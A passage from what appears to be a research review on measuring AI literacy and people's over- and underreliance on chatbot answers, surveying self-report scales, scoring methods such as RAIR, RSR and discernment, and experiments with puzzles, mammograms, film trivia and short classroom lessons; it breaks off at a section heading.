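The measure is still narrow because Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against outside sources and deciding whether to use AI at all. Observed tasks also take far longer than a questionnaire, and their results may depend on the subject and the chatbot. When the first chatbot failed, some of the French pupils had to switch to another, and the team had to check that the bad prompts still produced bad answers.

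PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, is due to include media and AI literacy in its 2029 round. The OECD plans to have pupils work in a simulated online environment with tools such as search, social media and generative AI, so that scores reflect what they do rather than how they rate themselves. How much the test shows about pupils' reliance on AI will depend on whether the simulated AI gives them sound answers as well as faulty ones.

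### How well people know their own performance

Self-report scales would measure AI literacy well if people could judge their own ability accurately. The best-known evidence on whether they can comes from Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

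Participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had solved the same problems without AI. They also overestimated their own scores, typically thinking they had got about 17 out of 20 when the average was about 13. A second experiment with 452 people found the same pattern. Unlike the first, it included its own group without AI. It also paid participants for accurate estimates, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the overestimates.

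Without AI, weak performers on this kind of task tend to overrate themselves more than strong performers do, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, overestimation no longer depended on skill. The study's press release from Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, partly blames users who stop at one prompt.

The finding that has attracted the most attention is that people who rated themselves as more AI literate were more confident and less accurate in judging their own performance. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire in which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Participants filled it in after working on the logic problems. People who think highly of themselves would give themselves high marks on SNAIL and also expect a high score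 on the problems, so the study doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes their judgement worse. To learn whether people who know more about AI are also worse judges of their own performance, someone would have to repeat the study with a test such as GLAT instead of self-ratings.

Even so, the result gives reason to doubt questionnaires that ask people to rate their own AI literacy. Critical appraisal of AI, which is close to the skill that literacy courses are meant to teach, was among the self-ratings associated with overconfidence.

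People underestimate themselves in some settings. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test before taking it. Those who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant guessed about half a question too low, and those without AI nearly one, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The two studies may disagree because participants in this one were predicting their results on a coming test, while those in the other were judging work they had just finished with ChatGPT's help.

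The effect of overconfidence also depends on which ability people overestimate. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overrated their own performance relied on an AI system less than others did and got fewer answers right as a result. People who overrate the work they do with AI, however, probably have less reason to check it, which would lead them to rely on the AI too much. A questionnaire score that mixes the two kinds of confidence predicts neither underreliance nor overreliance.

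People can misjudge how often they use AI as well as how skilled they are with it. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easiest versions, they predicted 20%, and the actual rate was 38%. Surveys that ask people how often they use chatbots may therefore underestimate use, at least for simple tasks.

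### AI literacy or self-confidence?

If questionnaires partly measure confidence, their scores should correlate with other measures of confidence. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 25,251 university students and found an overall correlation of 0.495 (95% credible interval 0.42 to 0.57). This means that one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

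The strength of the link depended on how the studies had measured AI literacy:

| Measure of AI literacy | Studies | Correlation with self-efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report scales that researchers made or combined themselves | 3 | 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Published AI literacy scales | 21 | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Stand-ins, such as how people perceive AI | 11 | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.65 |
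| Objective test | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 |

Students' ratings of their own AI literacy correlated strongly with their ratings of their self-efficacy, but the correlation nearly vanished when literacy was measured with a test. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from confident students rating themselves highly on both.

The evidence for this reading is thinner than the table suggests, because the objective figure comes from a single study. The three studies in the top row have exactly the same correlation and interval as the three that measured creative self-efficacy, so they may well be the same studies. If so, the high correlation could reflect the kind of self-efficacy measured as much as the home-made scale. The results also varied widely, with about 99% of the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce, so the average of 0.495 is a poor guide to what any one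 study will find. And 31 of the 36 studies surveyed students only once, so they can't show whether literacy raises confidence or confident people learn more about AI.

MAILS itself provides better support for the suspicion. It includes questions on both AI literacy and AI self-efficacy, and Carolus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two after allowing for measurement error. They still treat them as distinct, but a correlation that high means the two measures overlap almost entirely.

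Carolus and colleagues have a reasonable defence of self-report. They wanted to predict whether people will start using AI at work and keep using it, and in psychological theories of behaviour, people's belief in their own abilities is central to both. Confidence may therefore be the right thing to measure for an employer introducing a new tool, but it does not make people better at noticing when a chatbot is wrong.

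### What a better instrument would need

A test of appropriate reliance needs both right and wrong AI outputs, and a score that accounts for both. Suppose a test consists of 20 chatbot answers, ten right and ten wrong, and three people take it. Ana accepts all 20, Ben rejects all 20, and Chloe accepts eight of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. If the test had only the ten wrong answers, Ben would score ten out of ten and Chloe would score seven. With both kinds, researchers can calculate discernment, which is the percentage of right answers a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. Ana and Ben both score zero, while Chloe scores 80% minus 30%, or 50 percentage points.

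The proportion of wrong answers in a test is hard to choose. Someone who meets ten errors in 20 answers soon becomes suspicious and checks more than she does at home, where most answers are fine. At a more realistic error rate of one in ten, she would have to read 100 answers to meet ten wrong ones, and few volunteers would stay that long. Researchers should not announce that they are testing whether people spot mistakes, because this would also make participants check more than usual. Some of the wrong answers should be incomplete rather than false, such as a lease summary that omits the clause on notice.

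Measures of AI literacy need to separate it from subject knowledge. A nurse may catch a chatbot's error about drug doses because she knows about drugs, which reveals little about her AI literacy. Jin and colleagues tested how well students read charts and controlled for that skill in their analysis. A test can also supply the evidence with each answer, so that anyone who looks can find the mistake. For example, a teacher could hand out a lease along with a chatbot's answer about it.

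Any such test will also become outdated. One GLAT question asks whether a language model is unlikely to give an accurate real-time summary of financial markets, and the expected answer is yes, because its knowledge stops at a cutoff date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a student who knows this could answer no and lose a mark. Jin and colleagues expect to have to revise the test as students learn more, but it will also need revising as the systems change. The planted errors would need replacing too, since a person who can spot the mistakes chatbots made in 2024 may miss the ones they make now. Revision makes scores from different years harder to compare, so test designers usually keep some questions the same in every version. For AI literacy, those would have to be questions whose answers don't depend on the latest model, such as whether to read the lease before giving notice.

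## Experiments on how people check AI answers without training

To measure what a lesson changes, researchers first need to know how people treat AI answers without training. In most of the experiments below, people accepted the majority of the wrong answers they saw. How worrying that is depends partly on how the researchers scored people's responses and how many wrong answers they planted.

### Scoring a change of mind

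Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that distinguish mistakes people correct after seeing an AI's answer from new mistakes they make after seeing it. Counting how often people change their answers combines the two. In their method, each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again.

Picture a volunteer on a tenants' helpline who answers yes-or-no questions about leases and sees a chatbot's answer after giving her own. When the two disagree, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a later study using the same scheme, sets out:

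- She was wrong, the chatbot was right, and she switches.
- She was wrong, the chatbot was right, and she sticks to her answer.
- She was right, the chatbot was wrong, and she sticks to her answer.
- She was right, the chatbot was wrong, and she switches.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a participant's wrong answers that they correct when the chatbot is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of a participant's right answers that they keep when the chatbot is wrong.

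$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers she corrects after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that meet right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers she keeps against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that meet wrong advice}}$$

Someone with perfect judgement scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the chatbot scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

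Both ratios leave out the questions on which the person and the chatbot agree, even if both are wrong. They also can't be calculated without the person's own first answer, and a tenant who asks a chatbot about her notice period usually doesn't have one.

### A lesson that only makes people suspicious

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the volunteer starts with a RAIR of 0.90 and an RSR of 0.40. After a lesson on chatbot errors, her RAIR is 0.75 and her RSR is 0.55. She now keeps more of her right answers and also clings to more of her wrong ones. Whether callers get better advice depends on $p$, the share of disagreements in which the chatbot is right. Out of 100 disagreements, she ends up with this many correct answers:

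$$100 \times \left[\,p \times \text{RAIR} + (1-p) \times \text{RSR}\,\right]$$

If the chatbot is right in 80 of the 100 cases, then before the lesson she corrects 72 mistakes (90% of 80) and keeps 8 right answers (40% of 20), for a total of 80. After the lesson she corrects 60 and keeps 11, for a total of 71. The table repeats this calculation for less reliable chatbots and includes her scores if she always or never followed the chatbot.

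| Chatbot right in | Correct before lesson | Correct after lesson | Always follow | Never follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80 | 71 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 of 100 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 of 100 | 50 | 59 | 20 | 80 |

The same lesson costs her nine correct answers with a good chatbot and gains her nine with a bad one.

Everyday use probably looks more like the top row. If the chatbot gets 90% of lease questions right, she gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the chatbot alone is right on 27% of questions and she alone is right on 7%. The chatbot is right in 79% of their disagreements (27 of every 34). If an experimenter makes the chatbot wrong on half the questions, those figures become 15% and 35%, and the chatbot is right in only 30% of disagreements. In that experiment the lesson appears to help, because it raises her score from 55 to 61, although it would harm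 her callers.

Discernment, the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, is a better guide here. In these disagreements she accepted 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice before the lesson, and 75% and 45% after it. Her discernment was 30 percentage points both times. She became warier of all advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Psychologists often make this separation with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well someone tells two things apart (sensitivity, $d'$) from how readily she says yes (the criterion, $c$). With $H$ for the share of right advice she accepts and $F$ for the share of wrong advice she accepts,

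$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The volunteer's criterion moves from −0.77 to −0.27, closer to the neutral point of 0, because the lesson has made her less inclined to say yes. Her sensitivity falls from 1.03 to 0.80, so by this measure the lesson made her slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. The two measures disagree because the bell curve stretches out the extremes, and a drop from 90% to 75% counts for more than one from 60% to 45%. If a study reports a small gain in discernment by only one of these measures, it may have found nothing more than a shift in caution.

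Neither measure shows how much better a person could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) provides two scores for comparison. The baseline is the score from using only the person's answers or only the AI's. The benchmark is the score from combining the information in both as well as possible. In the top row of the table, the volunteer scored 80 before the lesson, the same as she would get by following the chatbot blindly, so her score is not evidence of judgement.

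Now suppose she also notes how sure she is of each first answer. In the 80-of-100 case, she is sure in 20 disagreements and right in 14 of them, and unsure in the other 80 and right in only 6. If she kept the answers she was sure of and followed the chatbot on the rest, she would get 14 plus 74, or 88 correct. That is eight above the baseline, and the most a lesson could gain her from this information. To reach 88, she would need to learn when to keep her own answer, whereas a general warning that chatbots make mistakes lowered her score to 71.

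The trade-off occurs in real data too. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with an AI's help. Showing explanations alongside the AI's confidence scores made them better at keeping their own right answers but worse at adopting the AI's right answers. The opposite shift, toward following the AI more, can also raise scores for appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, so there is no evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

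### Film questions the AI gets wrong

The most extreme baseline comes from a study in which the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the hairstyle of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The researchers chose details that hardly anyone describes online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer.

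Participants could always say they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without AI did so on 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it did so on 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with wrong answers the model had produced earlier, and the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with access to it got 9.2%.

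Some of these people had abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out. The number of right answers would not have fallen if the AI had only led people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer. The third experiment shows the shift in answers most clearly. In half the groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and the screen reminded them of this at every question. In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

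| Third experiment | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

By the payment rule, a typical participant with AI and money at stake lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without AI lost about 3. The loss with AI was substantial next to the basic fee of 30 pence. Money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but money raised that willingness by a similar, small amount with and without AI.

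Two other results are relevant to the tenant's mistake. People's confidence in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When the researchers showed the advice automatically, as search engines now often do, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on someone choosing to ask for advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had selected questions the model fails. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right had a fair reason to expect a right answer. A more cautious reading is that people don't notice when a question falls outside what a model is likely to know, and lessons could try to teach them to notice. Marcoccia and colleagues list the effect of AI literacy teaching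 as an open question.

Nearly all the advice in the film study was wrong, so the study tests whether people reject wrong advice but not whether they accept correct advice, which appropriate reliance also requires. The paper has not yet gone through peer review, according to IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro.

### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They mixed right and wrong advice, which makes their result easier to interpret. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator, in which the person hands over one step but keeps directing the reasoning.

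Participants worked on seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions are designed to bring an obvious but wrong answer to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short justification.

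In the first experiment, 359 people took part in person and consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, a discernment of about 13 percentage points. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

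The 79.8% figure overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot, though. The planted error was the answer that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who typed the chatbot's wrong answer would have typed it anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is better evidence of the harm, and it is still large.

On the same figures, people might reasonably keep deferring to AI. Even when its advice was wrong about half the time, people with access to AI averaged about 51%, compared with 46% alone. If they treated its answers the same way at any error rate, access would raise their average as long as the AI was wrong on fewer than about 64% of the puzzles. With an AI that was wrong on one in ten, they would solve about 67%. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational. It leads people to wrong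 answers when the AI is wrong, and they have no signal that it is. People with AI were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them much less often. These are correlations, and nobody in the study received training. In later experiments, Shaw and Nave added time pressure, then payment for right answers with feedback after each puzzle. Both changed how well people did overall, but neither removed the pattern. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for managers. However, the study used seven short trick puzzles, which are unlike ordinary work, and an employee who knows her own field may be harder to mislead.

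### Whether expertise protects people

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

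When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%. Experience weakened the effect, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with unaided reading, so some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate without any suggestion.

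A smaller experiment did include unaided reading, and there experience protected people better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, once with AI marks and once without. On the scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without its marks and only 23.3% with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group had only 30 readings, so one reader could shift these figures a lot. The AI's errors were also easier for an expert to check than those in Dratsch's study, because a false mark points to one spot while a wrong category applies to the whole image.

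People find it harder to catch what the AI has not marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from a radiology news site, describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that the AI's advice changed where they looked as well as what they concluded, so being sceptical of the AI's marks would not help them catch a cancer they had not looked at.

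These experiments measure how vulnerable readers are to an AI error, not whether AI harms patients. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts them with large trials of working systems. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. Overreliance must have occurred in that trial too, but the system was right often enough to outweigh it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or design-limited studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. None of the radiologists above had taken a course on AI errors, and a later section covers physicians who had.

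### Unaided skill after using AI

When no document settles a question, a person needs the same skill to check an AI's answer as to produce one. If using AI weakens that skill, it should eventually make people worse at checking too. Two recent studies tested whether using AI weakens the skill.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues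 treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

A flaw in this experiment probably inflated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it, because weak participants could pass with GPT-5's help. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone on fractions beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with 168 people in the analysis. The group that had used AI scored 76% and skipped 8% of the questions, while the other group scored 89% and skipped 1%.

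How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had similar scores on the preliminary test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may come from motivation. This is still the most useful result here for a teacher, because teachers can tell students to "ask for a hint, not the answer" and researchers can test whether that helps.

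Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct verdict, and afterwards judged new items without help. The conversations improved accuracy by 21% on average, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because participants got worse at spotting fakes.

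The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, think this may mean that AI help erodes people's ability to detect misinformation over time. The evidence is weaker than the headline figures make it look. Everyone in the study talked to the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how accuracy would have changed over a month without it. Participants judged only four new items after each conversation. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot joined in, did not change significantly. A real loss of skill should have appeared there too, so tiredness or a lingering effect of the conversation could explain some of the decline.

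Both studies examined what happens when people stop practising, but neither tested the second half of the argument, that people who lose skill catch fewer AI errors. The AI in both was right, or nearly always right, by design, because Liu and colleagues supplied the solutions and Rani and colleagues removed the six of 55 items that their system misjudged.

### Planted errors and ordinary use

The share of wrong answers varies enormously between these experiments, and in none of them did it come from a chatbot's ordinary error rate.

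| Experiment | AI answers that were wrong | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | Step 3.5 Flash, on questions it fails |
| Shaw and Nave | About half | GPT-4o, with hidden instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 | Suggestions presented as an AI's |
| Liu and colleagues | None | GPT-5, with the solutions supplied |
| Rani and colleagues | Close to none | GPT-4o with web search, on items it had judged correctly |

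Planted errors probably make participants more alert than they are at home, so people whose chatbot is wrong once in 50 answers may check even less than the participants did. But the participants had little at stake. Only 10 cents a question was at risk in the film study, Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, and the mammogram readings in Dratsch's study affected no patients. People who could lose a month's rent might take more care. Participants in the film study did so when money was involved, but most of the effect remained. Nobody knows which of these two biases is larger.

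Several of the experiments also discouraged participants from looking things up, which is the most useful way to check an answer. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside sources on the test, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use external aids. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked the films up. The experiments therefore mostly measured whether people could spot a mistake by thinking about it, whereas the tenant could have caught hers by looking it up. People might check better in daily life than these figures suggest, because they can look things up, or they might not bother. These experiments can't show which is true.

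The use of older models limits these experiments less than it first appears. When the film researchers tested newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on their questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Repeating the experiment with those models would produce fewer wrong answers and probably a smaller loss of accuracy. But the participants were responding to fluent, plausible answers, which newer models produce at least as well. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct, the case that now matters most.

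Most of this research also uses questions with one right answer. Welzel and Vincent (2026) point out in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that studies of overreliance have mainly used multiple-choice decisions, so they had 47 people write an analysis and a creative piece based on a short story. For some of the tasks, the screen showed an AI suggestion that the researchers had already checked for accuracy. Writers who saw a fully formed AI response produced text closer to it in wording and sentiment. RAIR and RSR cannot score this effect, because the writers had no right answer to keep or abandon. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord may send one that contains no errors but makes a weaker case than she would have made herself.

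## Experiments on short lessons in AI literacy

A lesson in AI literacy should lead people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The four main experiments in this section tested lessons lasting from about four minutes to two hours, and their results conflict. Pupils rejected more of a chatbot's correct advice after one lesson, but became choosier about prompts and asked the chatbot more questions after another.

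### Lessons people read

Early experiments that used short texts as lessons had encouraging results. Puppart and Aru (2025) summarise two of them in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text warning people that a machine-learning model does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance, and in 2022 they published a further study of machine-learning literacy and laypeople's reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

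Earlier experiments like these had used simulated AI systems and mostly university students. Puppart and Aru tested whether a written lesson would also help school pupils who were using ChatGPT. They invited 72 Estonian schools, ten of which took part, and 42 final-year pupils completed the online study in October 2024. The analysis covers 36 of them, 19 randomly assigned to the lesson and 17 to a control text.

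Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson text also explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, described its main risks and limitations, and taught pupils how to write prompts and use it wisely. Screenshots showed real mistakes it had made. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the lesson text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

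They then worked on eight puzzles from the Kangaroo maths competition, written for pupils about five years younger. A screenshot of ChatGPT's solution appeared under each puzzle, and the solution was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils had to say whether they would use it, and those who said no chose from four other answers. In one puzzle, they had to use the readings of a faulty scale to work out which of several objects was heaviest. ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

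| | Lesson text | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discernment | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Discernment, in the last row, follows from the first two rows. It was about ten points lower in the lesson group, which accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice almost twice as often.

Only the rise in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025). The seven-point fall in overreliance could easily be chance, but a group of 36 is too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95% interval, based on the reported averages and spreads, runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data can show. Puppart and Aru say larger experiments are needed but expect any effect to be modest.

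As with the helpline volunteer, the lesson would look worse with a better chatbot. If ChatGPT had been right on nine puzzles in ten, and pupils had accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates as they did, pupils who had the lesson would have made the right decision about 62% of the time, and those without it about 77%.

Puppart and Aru are unsure why this happened. They suggest that pupils may already have known ChatGPT's limits. The lesson group reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson put pupils off ChatGPT in general, because pupils would then have accepted less wrong advice too. But the lesson group did accept slightly less wrong advice, and the study was too small to rule this explanation out.

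The lesson didn't make pupils take longer over their decisions either. Pupils who took longer over wrong advice tended to accept less of it (a correlation of −0.41), but pupils who took longer over right advice also tended to reject more of it (0.35). Slower pupils may just have been more inclined to reject advice of either kind, so these correlations don't establish that encouraging people to slow down would help.

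The measure of underreliance is also imperfect. A pupil who said no because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself counted as rejecting the advice, even if she thought it was probably right. ChatGPT's answer was missing from the four options, so if she worked out the same answer, she could not choose it. The researchers also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson text. They don't mention a similar rule for the control text, and if there was none, the exclusion removed careless readers from only one of the two groups.

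### Lessons people practise

Practice with feedback has also failed, though it sounds more promising than reading a text. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 adults to judge whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants made a first guess, then saw an AI system's advice, with highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The advice was correct for 80% of the reviews.

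Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 of the participants did a "debugging" exercise on eight more. They decided whether the AI's advice was right, corrected its highlighting, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback. He et al. expected the exercise to teach people when to rely on the AI. Instead, the trained participants' accuracy fell from 67% in the first batch to 63% in the second. The share of their own mistakes that they corrected when the AI was right also fell, from 38% to 30%. Someone who had followed the AI every time would have scored 80%.

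He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off it. The AI was wrong on half of the exercise's reviews but only a fifth of the test's, so the exercise made the AI look worse than it was. However, trained participants thought the AI was right about six times in ten both before and after the exercise, so the exercise can't have changed their opinion much. The changes also did not differ significantly from those in the untrained group. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study instead of the planned 30, and tiredness may explain some of the decline.

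A workshop in a French middle school had better results. Clerc and colleagues gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour session on how language models produce text, why they make mistakes, and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. The class first discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Small groups then received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and rewrote the prompt or asked another question if needed. The later test used different topics.

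Two days later these pupils solved the six science problems described in the section on measurement, half of which came with a suggested prompt that left out important information. Pupils in other classes, who had not attended the workshop, did the same problems.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted prompts that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-written prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
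| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike the Estonian pupils, these pupils became warier mainly of poor prompts. Workshop pupils accepted 15 percentage points fewer poor prompts than the others and about 5 points fewer good ones. However, the difference between these two gaps was not significant (p = .228), and neither was the difference in how well the groups told good prompts from poor ones (p = .150). The table therefore can't rule out that the workshop mostly made pupils more reluctant to use any suggested prompt.

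Other results make that less likely. Pupils also judged whether each of the chatbot's answers was correct. Poor prompts usually produce poor answers, and the workshop pupils' judgements reflected the difference between good and poor prompts more clearly than the other pupils' did (p = .012). This judgement task is the study's closest measure of critical evaluation.

Workshop pupils also seem to have handled the chatbot more skilfully. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt with their own than on problems where they kept it, while workshop pupils scored no lower. Workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt wrote better final answers, but the other pupils' follow-up questions didn't seem to help them. Perhaps the workshop pupils asked better questions, but the researchers can't check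 because they didn't collect the chats, to protect the pupils' privacy.

The questionnaires alone would have shown almost none of this. Before the test, pupils answered 24 questions about their views of generative AI and 18 about how they monitor their own thinking. Their scores had effectively no correlation with their test results (0.01 and 0.04, respectively). The workshop also produced no reliable change on any of the six parts of the AI questionnaire.

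This is the most encouraging experiment here, but it was not randomised. Classes attended the workshop according to their timetable, and the researchers had no measure of the pupils' prior ability in science. A class with a better science teacher might have asked more follow-up questions even without the workshop. The analysis also treats pupils as separate cases although the researchers assigned whole classes, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

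In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, a number equal to more than a fifth of those who took it. Clerc and colleagues attribute the absences to end-of-year scheduling. If so, they may have had little effect on the results, but if the least interested pupils stayed away, the workshop group would look better than it should. Finally, the comparison group had no alternative lesson, so the workshop pupils spent two extra hours with people who cared how they used a chatbot. That attention could have affected them as much as the content did.

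### Learning how a model is trained

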